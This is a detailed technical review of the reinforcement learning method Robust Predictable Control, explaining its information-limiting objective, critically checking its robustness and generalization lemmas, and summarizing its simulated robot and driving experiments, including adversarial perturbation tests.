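# Robust Predictable Control: Benjamin Eysenbach's case for policies that use few bits of information

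## What the paper proposes and how the method works

Robust predictable control (RPC) is a method for training artificial agents to do a task while using as little information as possible from what they observe. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) presented it in *Robust Predictable Control* that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Benjamin Eysenbach was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who also worked at Google Brain, one of Google's research groups. Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon and Sergey Levine of Berkeley and Google Brain were his doctoral advisers, according to Princeton University, where Eysenbach now teaches. The three argue that an agent that uses little information will behave more predictably, withstand disturbances better and generalize better to new tasks.

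RPC is a reinforcement learning method, which means that an agent learns from rewards. Schwarz (2024), in *Ben Eysenbach, an expert in reinforcement learning, joins the faculty*, gives the example of a robot that learns to clean a room from feedback, without being told whether to start with the clothes, the windows or the bed. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation sₜ, takes an action aₜ and collects a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). It chooses actions using a policy, here a neural network that takes observations as input. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards, where a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ so that later rewards count less. γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the episode continues after each step, and RPC relies on this interpretation when it counts bits.

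### The diagnosis

Generalization, robustness to attack and building good world models are separate specialties within reinforcement learning. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that the problems in all three often arise because "autonomous agents use too many bits from their environment." For example, a car's camera delivers millions of bits, but a lane-keeping feature needs only the few that describe the car's position relative to its lane. An agent that relies on the rest risks overfitting, which means learning accidental features of its training task that will not hold elsewhere.

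They also argue that ignoring information makes an agent more robust. If an agent ignores 99.9% of the bits it receives, corrupting a bit at random will probably not change its behavior. This argument holds for random corruption, but it doesn't settle what happens when an adversary targets the bits the agent uses. The diagnosis as a whole is a proposal about where to look for a common cause, and the authors support it with examples.

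### Measuring and limiting information

Limiting the information that an internal code z carries about an input x requires measuring it, usually as mutual information. This is the average of log p(z | x) − log p(z), which measures how much more probable the code becomes once the input is known. Mutual information is one bit if z copies a fair coin flip and zero if z is unrelated to the flip. Base-2 logarithms give bits and natural logarithms give nats, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits.

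In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck, which trains a code to carry as much information as possible about what one wants to predict and as little as possible about everything else in the input. This is hard to do in practice because computing p(z), the overall distribution of codes, means averaging over every input the system might receive. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alemi, Fischer and colleagues replaced p(z) with a stand-in distribution, the prior, which they fixed as a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The resulting estimate is never smaller than the true mutual information between input and code, so keeping the estimate low keeps the true value low. The worse the prior matches the codes that actually occur, the larger the overestimate. This method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), cut a plain network's error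 rate from 1.38% to 1.13% on a standard set of handwritten digits. Errors rose sharply once the code carried less than about 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to tell ten digits apart.

Several groups had used the VIB in reinforcement learning before RPC. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, reasoned that an agent early in training has seen little beyond the area around its starting point, and that a bottleneck would keep the network from fitting chance patterns in this limited data. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, maximized reward under a limit on information and included the information penalty in the reward. They had to raise the penalty gradually because a large one at the start obscured the signal the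 agent needed to learn from. In a task where a cart balances a pole, they trained on pole lengths between 0.45 and 0.55, and the resulting policy still balanced a pole of length 6.8. *InfoBot* (2019) instead used a bottleneck to limit how much the policy depends on its goal.

Igl's and Lu's groups compressed each observation on its own, against a fixed prior. The five-hundredth observation of an episode therefore takes as many bits to encode as it would if the agent had seen nothing before it.

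### What is special about sequences of decisions

RPC uses two facts that don't apply to image classification. First, consecutive observations are related, so an agent that knows where it is and what it has just done can often predict what it will see next. It then needs only the information in the new observation that it failed to predict. Second, an agent's actions determine what it will observe, so it can steer toward situations that are easy to predict.

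Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate this with driving on a crowded road. Overtaking and tailgating may shorten the trip, but they require close attention to other vehicles and fast reactions. A policy that can use only a little information should stay in its lane and leave a larger gap. Compression here changes how the policy acts as well as what it perceives, which is the main conceptual step beyond the earlier bottleneck methods.

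### The objective

RPC splits the policy into two networks. The encoder φ(zₜ | sₜ) maps the current observation to a probability distribution over representations, from which the agent samples zₜ. The high-level policy π(aₜ | zₜ) then chooses the action from zₜ alone, so the action can't depend on any information the encoder drops.

The goal is to maximize expected discounted reward subject to a limit on information:

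maximize E( Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ) subject to I(s₁, s₂, … ; z₁, z₂, …) ≤ C

Here C is the number of bits allowed per episode, which the user chooses in advance. The mutual information is measured between the whole sequence of observations and the whole sequence of representations, so representations that can be predicted from earlier ones use fewer bits. As in the VIB, the mutual information can't be computed exactly and has to be approximated with a prior, but a prior over sequences can use earlier representations to predict later ones. RPC learns this prior, m(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), as a network that takes the current representation and action and outputs a distribution over the next representation. Only the first representation of an episode, which has no predecessor, uses the standard bell curve as its prior.

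The information cost of an observation is then

log φ(zₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) − log m(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

and the constraint holds the discounted sum of these costs below C. (As printed, the paper's constraint sets the encoder's term for one step beside the prior's term for the next. Its modified reward compares both for the same representation, which is the reading that makes sense.) Because the predicted prior fits the actual representations better than a fixed bell curve can, the overestimate shrinks, and the same nominal budget leaves the agent more usable information.

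To enforce the limit, RPC gives information a price λ and folds it into the reward:

r̃ = r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ ( log m(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) − log φ(zₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) )

Eysenbach and colleagues explain that the agent has to "pay" for the bits in its new representation but gets a "refund" on those it had already predicted, so the bracketed term counts only the bits it did not predict.

The language comes from bits-back coding, an idea from data compression. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, examined how many bits it takes to send a number that needs only rough precision. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick an exact value from a distribution Q, then transmits that value with a code based on a prior P that both sides know. The receiver can later reconstruct Q and use it with the exact value to recover the random bits.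 Subtracting those bits from the message length leaves an average of log Q − log P bits. With the encoder as Q and the predicted prior as P, this is exactly RPC's measure of information use, except that Hinton and van Camp treat the Q term as the bits returned, while RPC treats the prior term that way.

The formula also applies to real messages. In *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019) built a working compressor on the principle and compressed images of handwritten digits to 1.41 bits per pixel, where the formula predicted 1.39. RPC uses the formula to count bits but doesn't send any messages.

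### A worked example

Suppose the representation is a single number, and that after looking at the current observation the encoder outputs N(2, 0.5²), a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The average information cost is the divergence between this curve and the prior. For an encoder with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a prior with mean μₘ and standard deviation σₘ, it comes to

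log(σₘ / σ) + (σ² + (μ − μₘ)²) / (2σₘ²) − ½

Against the fixed prior N(0, 1) of the VIB, the three terms are 0.69, 2.125 and −0.5, which add up to 2.32 nats. Predictions of differing quality give quite different bills:

| Prior | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, N(0, 1) | 2.32 | 3.3 |
| Good prediction, N(1.9, 0.5²) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Poor prediction, N(1, 0.5²) | 2.00 | 2.9 |

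The encoder's output is the same in every row, so the agent has the same amount of information about its surroundings each time. The rows differ only in how much of that information the agent failed to predict.

Suppose this agent is limited to 0.3 bits per observation, the figure Eysenbach and colleagues single out in the abstract on the conference's website. With a learned prior, it can take in a surprise of 2.9 bits about once every ten steps, provided the other nine go as predicted. With the fixed prior, every such observation uses 3.3 bits. To stay within the limit at each step, the encoder would have to output something like N(0.64, 1), which is so close to the prior that the agent would get almost no information from its observations.

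The agent also learns to avoid surprising states, as an example with the same numbers shows. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state the model predicts well, with a penalty of 0.02 nats before scaling by λ, while another earns 1.5 and leads to the poorly predicted state, with a penalty of 2 nats. Once λ exceeds about 0.25 per nat, the first action has the higher modified reward. Because the agent maximizes the sum of modified rewards over time, it also learns to avoid states that lead to surprises several steps later.

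A better model cannot always remove the problem. Suppose the car ahead brakes or does not brake with equal probability, and the encoder outputs N(1, 0.5²) in one case and N(3, 0.5²) in the other. The best single bell curve the model can predict has mean 2 and variance 1.25, so the average penalty stays at about 0.8 nats however long training continues. The encoder could stop distinguishing the two cases, but that would cause a collision when following closely. If the policy drops back far enough, the braking no longer matters to the next action, and the encoder can leave it out without losing reward.

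### The training loop

RPC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) alongside a network that estimates future reward (the critic). SAC also adds a bonus to the reward for keeping actions random. It is still in use; *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) applies it to an underwater robot that follows pipelines. RPC keeps most of SAC's components, including a store of past experience called the replay buffer and a pair of critics, and uses the lower of the two critics' estimates.

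1. Draw a batch of past transitions from the replay buffer. Each consists of an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation.
2. Run the encoder and the predicted prior on the batch and compute the average information cost.
3. Subtract λ times the cost from the reward.
4. Move the critic's estimate Q(sₜ, aₜ) toward the modified reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step.
5. Adjust the encoder, the predicted prior and the high-level policy together so as to raise Q(sₜ, aₜ) + λ(log m − log φ).
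6. Adjust the price by the rule log λ ← log λ − η(C − cost), where η is a small step size.

The last step adjusts λ automatically, so the user never has to guess how heavily to penalize information use. When the agent uses more bits than its budget allows, C − cost is negative and λ goes up; when it uses fewer, λ comes down. λ starts at one millionth, so training begins as almost ordinary reinforcement learning and the penalty becomes significant later. Lu's group had to arrange a similar delay by increasing the penalty gradually. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) had already used the same method to hold the randomness of a policy at a target level.

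In this rule, C is the bitrate, the average number of bits per observation, whereas in the objective it was the total per episode. If we read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step, γ = 0.99 gives an average episode of 100 steps, so 0.3 bits per observation amounts to 30 bits per episode.

The critic receives the full observation. Eysenbach and colleagues note in the first version of the paper, from September 2021, that the objective requires compressing only the policy, so the critic may use side information that the policy lacks. The agent does not need the critic after training.

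### One objective for three networks

In much of model-based reinforcement learning, researchers train a model of the world to be accurate and a policy to earn reward inside it. These aims can conflict, and the policy may end up exploiting the model's mistakes. RPC trains the encoder, the predicted prior and the high-level policy on the same objective. The prior improves it by predicting better, the encoder by producing representations that are easier to predict, and the high-level policy by visiting states where the predictions are accurate. Eysenbach and colleagues call the result self-consistent. They also expect such an agent to manage for a while without new observations by relying on its own predictions, and they offer a proof to support this.

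RPC also has a practical advantage over methods that give an agent memory. Those methods usually have to train on long sequences of experience and pass corrections backward through every step, while RPC learns from single transitions and never has to sample from its own predictions during training.

The critic's term in the objective keeps the encoder from ignoring every observation. Doing so would reduce the information penalty to zero, but the agent would earn little reward. Robust Predictable Control derives the form of the best encoder. When the weight on the penalty is 1, this encoder is the predicted prior multiplied by the exponential of the critic's value, then rescaled to a proper distribution. If an observation makes no difference to future reward, the multiplier is constant, so the encoder returns the prediction and the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the encoder departs from the prediction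 and incurs a penalty.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the family that includes SAC, is a special case of this method. It results when the representation is the action itself, which the high-level policy passes on unchanged, and a uniform distribution over actions replaces the predicted prior. The log m term is then constant, leaving only log φ(aₜ | sₜ) to penalize. This penalty rewards random actions, exactly as SAC's entropy bonus does. SAC therefore already performs a crude form of compression relative to a fixed prior. The authors suggest that this compression may explain some of SAC's known benefits, though the equivalence alone does not show that it does.

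### What "simple" means here

Eysenbach and colleagues describe RPC as a way to learn simple policies, but "simple" has several meanings in this literature. It can mean that a policy uses few bits from its observations, or that its behavior is predictable. They connect these two meanings through their "key observation" that "a policy's behavior is simple if it is predictable". "Simple" can also mean that the network is small, or that its weights take few bits to describe, which was Hinton and van Camp's goal. RPC does nothing to reduce size, so "compressed policy" in this context never means a smaller file. In the standard version, the encoder, predicted prior and high-level policy each have two layers of 256 units, and the predicted prior is an extra network that SAC doesn't have.

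Policies that use few bits are usually predictable, but not always. The predicted prior receives the agent's action as an input, so the information penalty covers how the world responds to an action, not the choice of action. An agent that ignored its observations and acted on coin flips would use no bits, yet a bystander could not predict what it would do next. RPC trains the agent to be predictable to its own model, given the action it has just taken. It is plausible that other people will also find the behavior easier to anticipate, and the driving example makes this idea attractive, but the objective does not require it.

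## What the theorems prove about robustness and generalization

Eysenbach and colleagues support their argument with three lemmas (numbered here as in the NeurIPS version). Lemma 5.1 covers an agent that moves to a new environment, and Lemmas 5.2 and 5.3 cover an agent that stops receiving observations. The paper has no theorem about adversaries or changed physics, such as a heavier robot, so it supports its claims about those kinds of robustness with experiments.

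### Acting without observations

When observations stop, an RPC agent can take each new representation from the predicted prior instead of the encoder. This is called the open-loop policy, and the same agent with its encoder working is called the reactive policy. Both act in the real environment through the same high-level policy. If the agent used exactly zero bits of information, the encoder would always return what the prior predicted, and the two policies would behave identically. Lemmas 5.2 and 5.3 extend this result to agents that use a little information.

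Lemma 5.2 gives a floor for the open-loop return, computed from how the agent performs while it can see:

E_open( Σ γᵗ rₜ ) ≥ f( E_reactive( Σ γᵗ [ (1 − γ) log rₜ + log m − log φ ] ) ), with f(x) = γ/(1 − γ) · e^(x/γ)

The function f rises with x, so training that raises the expression inside it also raises the floor.

The proof first rewrites the discounted return as the expected reward at the last step of an episode of random length. It then computes the open-loop return from trajectories of the reactive policy, weighting each by the ratio of its probability under the open-loop policy to its probability under the reactive one. The environment and the high-level policy contribute the same factors to both probabilities, so these cancel and only the ratio of m to φ remains at each step. Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, turns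 those ratios into the information cost.

For example, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step with γ = 0.99 has a return of 99. If its policy uses no information, the lower bound is also 99, the highest possible value. At 0.1 nats per step, the bound falls by a factor of e¹⁰, to about 0.0045.

The lemma also applies to a different objective from the one used in the experiments. It scores the agent on the logarithms of its rewards, so every reward must be positive. The experimental agents maximize ordinary reward, and in one driving task Eysenbach and colleagues subtract 50 for a crash. One could treat the ordinary reward as the logarithm of some other reward, but the guarantee would then cover the exponentiated reward, which a few very good steps can dominate. Lemma 5.2 is a reason to expect that compression helps blind performance, but it doesn't guarantee this for the agents in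 the experiments.

Lemma 5.3 drops the logarithm and compares the two policies directly:

E_open( return ) ≥ E_reactive( return ) − R_max · √(C/2)

The gap in expected return can't exceed R_max, the largest return any trajectory can give, times the difference between the two policies' distributions over trajectories. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions. The shared terms cancel as before, so the divergence equals the total information the policy uses, which training keeps below C, the information budget per episode.

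The printed proof has two repairable slips. Pinsker's inequality limits only half of the quantity the proof applies it to, so the stated constant is right only if returns can't be negative. The proof also adds up the information used at each step without discounting it, whereas C limits the discounted sum. Running the argument separately for each possible episode length, as in Lemma 5.2, fixes the discounting problem. At γ = 0.99, this fix changes the constant by about half a percent, provided R_max is redefined as the return from earning the highest possible reward at every step.

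The bigger problem is the size of the bound. If returns can't be negative, no agent can lose more than R_max, so the bound is informative only when √(C/2) is below 1, which means less than 2 nats per episode. Robust Predictable Control notes in its appendix that at γ = 0.99 this requires less than 0.02 nats per step, but its experiments include bitrates of 0.1 and 0.3.

| Cost per step | C per episode | Largest loss, as a multiple of R_max (cost in nats) | Same, if the cost is in bits |
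|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The last column is included because this form of Pinsker's inequality needs nats. Robust Predictable Control reports bitrates in bits but doesn't mention converting them from the natural logarithms its software computes. At 0.1 and 0.3, the bound guarantees nothing in either unit. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% would require an information rate 1,500 times smaller than 0.3 nats per step. The bound is less restrictive for shorter tasks. At γ = 0.9, it gives some guarantee for rates below 0.2 nats per step.

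A better proof would not make the result useful at these bitrates. An agent can use few bits per step and still lose nearly all its reward when observations stop, if the reward depends on those bits. Suppose an agent must pass ten gates in a 100-step episode, each open on the left or the right at random, and earns a reward only if it passes them all. It needs one bit per gate, or 0.1 bits per step on average. It always succeeds when it can see the gates, but without observations it has to guess ten times and succeeds in about one of every 1,024 episodes.

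The bound on the loss is smaller when only some observations go missing. Robust Predictable Control proves the case where all of them do, but if each observation drops out independently with probability p, the same argument gives a loss of at most R_max · √(pC/2), because the agent loses only the information in the missing observations. With γ = 0.99, this bound is informative as long as fewer than one observation in five is missing at 0.1 nats per step, or fewer than one in fifteen at 0.3 nats.

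### Lemma 5.1 and the theorem behind it

For generalization, the authors picture all the randomness in an environment as a string of b random bits, drawn before the episode starts. Once the string is fixed, the environment is deterministic, so the original environment M is a mixture of deterministic ones. According to Lemma 5.1, a policy's return on one of these, M̂, will probably be close to its average return over the mixture:

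P( | R(M̂) − R(M) | > ε ) ≤ (C + 1) / (2bε² − 1)

With b = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and C = 30, the right-hand side is 31/199, or about 0.16. This would be a useful guarantee at a bitrate where Lemma 5.3 gives none. *Robust Predictable Control* describes the proof as a direct application of a theorem from *Learners that Use Little Information* by Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), so the result depends on whether that theorem applies here.

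Bassily and colleagues study an algorithm that receives m independent labeled examples and outputs a rule for labeling new ones. They let d be the mutual information, in bits, between the examples and the rule. They prove in Theorem 8 that the rule's error rate on those examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε with probability below (d + 1)/(2mε² − 1).

The proof starts with a rule chosen before anyone sees the data. Its error rate on the examples is an average of m independent outcomes, so by Chernoff's inequality it differs from the true error rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). A rule chosen after seeing the data may fit them by accident. But if the rule carries only d bits about the data, it can't be tailored to them very closely, and the probability of such a gap rises only to the stated bound. The same paper also shows the limits of this guarantee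 by constructing an algorithm that reveals only a constant number of bits about its examples, yet with probability at least 1/m outputs a rule that is wrong half the time.

Lemma 5.1 replaces m with b and d with C, and neither substitution works. The quantity d measures what the learned rule retains from training, whereas C measures what a finished policy takes in from its observations while it acts. Lemma 5.1 starts from a given policy, so there is no training set to overfit. Chernoff's inequality applies to m because m counts independent examples whose errors are averaged, but return isn't an average over the b random bits, and a single bit may determine all of it.

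A counterexample shows that the lemma is false as stated. In it, one coin flip among the 10,000 bits determines whether the episode's return is 0 or 1, whatever the agent does. A policy that ignores its observations has C = 0 and an average return of 0.5. Its return on every deterministic version of the environment is 0 or 1, so it always differs from the average by 0.5. But according to the lemma, the probability of a difference larger than 0.1 is at most 1/199, or about 0.5%. Adding random bits that affect nothing could make the bound arbitrarily small, since that raises b and leaves the task unchanged.

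A sound version of Theorem 8 would compare a policy's average return on n independently drawn training environments with its expected return on new ones. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the theorem's argument would then give an upper bound of (d + 1)/(2nε² − 1) on the probability that the two differ by more than ε, where d is the information that the policy's weights hold about the training environments. RPC doesn't limit d. With a single training environment, the denominator is negative for any ε below about 0.7, so the bound is meaningless there.

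Eysenbach and colleagues described this lemma more confidently in the NeurIPS version than in the September 2021 preprint, but they added no mathematical support, since the formula and its one-line proof stayed the same. In the preprint, they put the lemma last, introduced better generalization as "one oft-cited benefit of compression" and concluded that compressed policies "may generalize better". In the NeurIPS version, they put it first, as "our main result", and concluded that compressed policies "generalize well". They had already claimed better generalization to new tasks in the preprint's abstract, but based that claim on experiments.

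### Does compression help in supervised learning?

The published version introduces Lemma 5.1 with the claim that compression is "well known" to improve generalization in supervised learning, where a network learns from labeled examples. Researchers have disputed this for years. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) argued that a deep network's hidden layers must compress the input, and concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization". Tishby and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv later reported that networks first fit their data and then go through a compression phase, which was supposed to explain why they generalize.

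Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduced the compression phase with the original network's tanh units. The output of these units levels off at both ends. When they switched to ReLU units, which level off only at zero and are more common in practice, information about the input kept rising throughout training, and the networks could still generalize. They found "no evident causal connection" between compression and generalization in either direction.

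Part of their critique doesn't apply to RPC. In a network without noise, the information between input and hidden layer is generally infinite for continuous inputs, so the measured value depends on how the researcher groups the outputs into bins. They describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalize identically, but give different measured values. RPC's encoder is random by design, so the amount of information it uses is well defined. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) starts from the same objections and tries to rebuild the theory around synergy, meaning information that inputs carry only in combination.

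The argument for RPC depends on compression being enough for generalization, or at least helping, but not on its being necessary. The more damaging result is therefore from Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*. They proved that compressed features make learning easier when the features are fixed in advance, but the guarantee disappears when the network learns its features from the same training data. In their example, an encoder memorizes the training set and outputs the correct label for each input in it. With two equally common labels, this representation carries just one bit and retains everything relevant about the training data, but its output on new inputs can be arbitrary.

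The same failure could happen in reinforcement learning. An encoder could recognize each maze it was trained on and pass along a single bit, "left" or "right". The bitrate would be tiny, but the policy would be useless in a new maze.

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, found what was missing. For an encoder learned from n training examples, they proved that the gap between training and test performance is at most roughly

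√( ( I(X; Z | Y) + I(φ; S) ) / n )

The first term is the information that the representation Z keeps about the input X beyond what the label Y accounts for. The second is the information that the encoder φ holds about the training set S. Compressing the representation reduces the first term, but an encoder that memorizes the training set makes the second large. The theorem supports the idea that compression can help, though Kawaguchi and colleagues stress that it is only one way to control the gap. They also note that bounds like Bassily's can't justify compressing representations, because those bounds use only the information between the training set and the entire model.

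They tested this on 540 image classifiers. The best measure of representation compression alone had a linear correlation of 0.72 with the generalization gap, and adding the encoder term raised it to 0.85. The rank correlation rose only from 0.85 to 0.86, so in ordinary networks representation compression alone is a good guide to which models generalize. That may not hold once training targets compression directly, as RPC does. In a separate experiment on small clustering tasks, imposing an information bottleneck made representation compression a worse predictor of generalization.

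*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that the effect of compression on generalization varies with architecture and dataset, and that compressed representations sometimes generalize worse. Whether compression helps seems to depend partly on how well the network can solve the task.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved that the encoder term is never larger than the average number of bits needed to describe the network's parameters. To estimate this number from training alone, they train the network on growing portions of the data, have it predict each new batch of labels before learning from it, and count the extra bits this takes compared with the fully trained network. On two standard image datasets, this count correlated with the generalization gap at above 0.9. A generalization theorem for RPC would likewise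 have to limit what the weights retain from training as well as what the policy takes from each observation.

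## What the authors' experiments found

Eysenbach and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. Most of the agents control the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker or the four-legged Ant, which are robots from standard benchmarks. Others drive a car or move a robot arm. The authors wanted to show that RPC earns more reward than other compression methods at the same bitrate, and to find out how compressed policies behave once trained.

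### Reward at a fixed bitrate

For the compression test, they held every method to the same bitrate and compared returns. In four of the six tasks, taken from the OpenAI Gym collection of test environments, the agent observed a list of numbers such as joint angles. In the other two, from the DeepMind Control Suite, it observed images. They trained each method five times per task, using different random seeds, for three million steps per run. A run's score is the average of its last 50 evaluations, which cover the final 500,000 steps.

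RPC had three rivals, all with the fixed prior of the VIB. Plain VIB followed Igl's group. "VIB+reward" followed Lu's group and also subtracted the information cost from the reward. "VIB+RNN" added a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. On Walker, at 0.3 bits per observation, the returns were:

| Method | Prior | Information cost in the reward | Memory | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
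| RPC | Predicted | Yes | No | 3,562 |
| VIB+RNN | Fixed | No | Yes | 1,978 |
| VIB+reward | Fixed | Yes | No | about 530 |
| VIB | Fixed | No | No | about 530 |

(The authors' own summary table credits the reward term to VIB+RNN instead of VIB+reward. The two marks seem to have changed places, since the text describes the methods as above.)

VIB+reward is RPC without the predicted prior, so the prior accounts for the increase from about 530 to 3,562. With a fixed prior, adding the information cost to the reward made almost no difference. The authors didn't test an agent with a predicted prior and an ordinary reward, so it's hard to tell how much of RPC's gain comes from predicting well and how much from steering toward states that are easy to predict.

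VIB+RNN could in theory learn to do what RPC does, because its memory lets it anticipate what comes next. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect it performed worse because recurrent networks are hard to train. RPC also trained about 25% faster. The researchers left VIB+RNN out of the image tasks to save computing time, although their experiments were modest by the standards of the field. Each took about a day, and only those with images needed a GPU.

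RPC's bit count includes only the information it fails to predict, so an RPC agent at 0.3 bits can have much more information about the robot's state than a VIB agent at 0.3 bits. The Walker result therefore doesn't show that RPC can walk with less information about the state.

In the abstract on the conference's website, Eysenbach and colleagues say RPC's advantage over a standard bottleneck is "up to 5×" when both use 0.3 bits per observation. The ratio in the Walker figures is larger, about 6.7, and the authors don't say which comparison the 5 comes from. RPC did better on almost all the tasks, most clearly at low bitrates. Five runs per method is a small sample, since results in reinforcement learning can vary widely between seeds. When You, Wang and Liu (2025) reran RPC for *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, they used 20 runs per task.

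### Driving and walking with few bits

Eysenbach and colleagues tested their motivating example, a driver who hangs back in traffic, in a driving simulator. On a two-way road, the agent earned reward for driving fast and could overtake in the oncoming lane. It crashed so often at first that they added a penalty of 50 for a crash. After 100,000 training steps, agents with higher bitrates passed more cars than tightly compressed agents did.

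They then disabled overtaking to study following distance on its own. To encourage aggressive driving, they set the reward to (x/2000)¹⁰, where x is the distance traveled, so driving 10% farther multiplied the reward by about 2.6. An agent limited to 0.1 bits per observation still left a larger gap than an uncompressed one. Agents used more bits when another car was within 15 meters, and the compressed agent avoided those situations by staying more than 30 meters behind.

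This is good evidence that compression changes what an agent does as well as what it perceives, because the extra bits appear in just the situations the compressed agent avoids. The steep reward complicates the comparison. It makes the compressed agent's caution more notable, since the agent has a strong reason to hurry, but it probably also makes the uncompressed agent more reckless than an ordinary reward would. Passing and following distance also measure safety only indirectly, and a crash rate would have been more direct.

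For a similar reason, a walking robot with a compressed policy took longer strides. The policy needed many more bits whenever a foot touched the ground, and with longer strides the robot put its feet down less often.

### Where the bits go

An agent that can use only a limited number of bits should use them on the observations that matter. To test this, the authors trained an agent on HalfCheetah at a bitrate of 10 and sampled many states. For each state, they estimated how much the agent's expected return changed when it read the new observation instead of relying on its prediction, and compared this value with the number of bits the agent used on the observation. The agent used more bits on the more valuable observations, as the authors' formula for the best encoder implies. Both quantities depend on the encoder that the agent learned, so the result is mainly a check that training works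 as intended.

The authors also counted how many of the representation's 50 numbers the policy used. An uncompressed policy used all 50, a policy with a bitrate of 10 used 10, and one with a bitrate of 0.3 used two. A number counts as used if the encoder's output for it differs from the predicted prior. A number that the model predicts perfectly adds nothing to the bitrate, even if the high-level policy relies on it, so the policy at 0.3 may act on more than the two numbers that carry new information.

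On HalfCheetah, they also ran the predicted prior forward on its own outputs, without new observations, and compared the results with the encoder's representations. The predictions closely matched the six numbers in those representations that varied most.

### Missing observations

The lemmas guarantee little at practical bitrates about agents that lose their observations, so the evidence for this kind of robustness is mostly experimental. Eysenbach and colleagues dropped each observation independently, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. RPC filled each gap with its own prediction. For comparison, they trained a separate model to fill the gaps for a standard reinforcement learning policy. One version predicted the next observation, and another predicted a representation of it. VIB+RNN filled its gaps with samples from its prior. None of the agents had trained with missing observations.

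All the methods performed similarly when no observations were missing. When a large share were missing, RPC earned more reward than the other methods on HalfCheetah and Walker. RPC's advantage probably comes from its compressed policy or from training the policy and model together. It doesn't come from a bigger model, because the separate models had the same architecture as RPC's predicted prior.

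The bitrate was 0.1 on HalfCheetah and 3.0 on Walker, and the authors don't explain the 30-fold difference. At a bitrate of 3.0 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss from missing observations is informative only when fewer than about one observation in a hundred is missing, so the Walker result goes well beyond what they proved.

Someone who expected sensors to fail would probably train the agent with observations missing. The experiment doesn't include such an agent, so it shows that RPC copes with missing observations without being trained for them, but not that it does better than an agent that was.

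### Adversarial attacks

To see how compressed policies fare against an adversary that targets the bits they use, the authors attacked Ant in two ways.

To attack the dynamics, the adversary moved the robot into a slightly different state, chosen to make the policy perform as badly as possible. It searched for this state with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the most damaging direction while keeping the total change within a set size. Eysenbach and colleagues attacked 20 states from each policy's runs and averaged the results. A policy compressed to 0.3 bits withstood large attacks better than an uncompressed one. With the uncompressed policy, the robot was most vulnerable just before its feet left the ground, because its last push determines its path through the air.

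For the attack on observations, the adversary left the robot where it was and falsified what it observed, at every step of the episode. Policies that used fewer bits earned higher returns. Ant flipped over when its policy used 3 bits or more, and stayed upright when it used fewer. (The authors attribute the flipping to perturbed dynamics, but they report it as part of the observation experiment.)

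Both results favor compression, though the adversary may not have been very strong. In the observation attack, it took only three steps per state. It also measured damage with an estimate of future reward, which can be wrong, and it had to search through an encoder that is random by design. That randomness can hide the most damaging direction. A stronger attack might reduce the advantage of compression.

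### Heavier bodies and less friction

In the last robustness tests, the authors trained policies on the normal Ant, then multiplied the mass of every body part or reduced the friction of every surface on the robot and its surroundings. Compressed policies performed better than an uncompressed one under both changes. A comparison of policies using 0.3 and 3.0 bits showed that the choice of bitrate involves a trade-off between performance and robustness.

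They took this setup from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), in which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor trained agents against an adversary that interfered with their actions, then tested them on body masses not encountered in training. Eysenbach and colleagues used much larger changes because, they remark, standard reinforcement learning already withstood the smaller ones. These tests therefore show RPC's advantage only under severe changes. An ordinary policy may do just as well for a robot that is only slightly heavier than expected.

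This remark fits a later benchmark. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, found that leading algorithms not designed for robustness did about as well as those that were, and that agents tolerate disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or dynamics. RPC's robustness tests all concern observations or dynamics, which are the harder cases.

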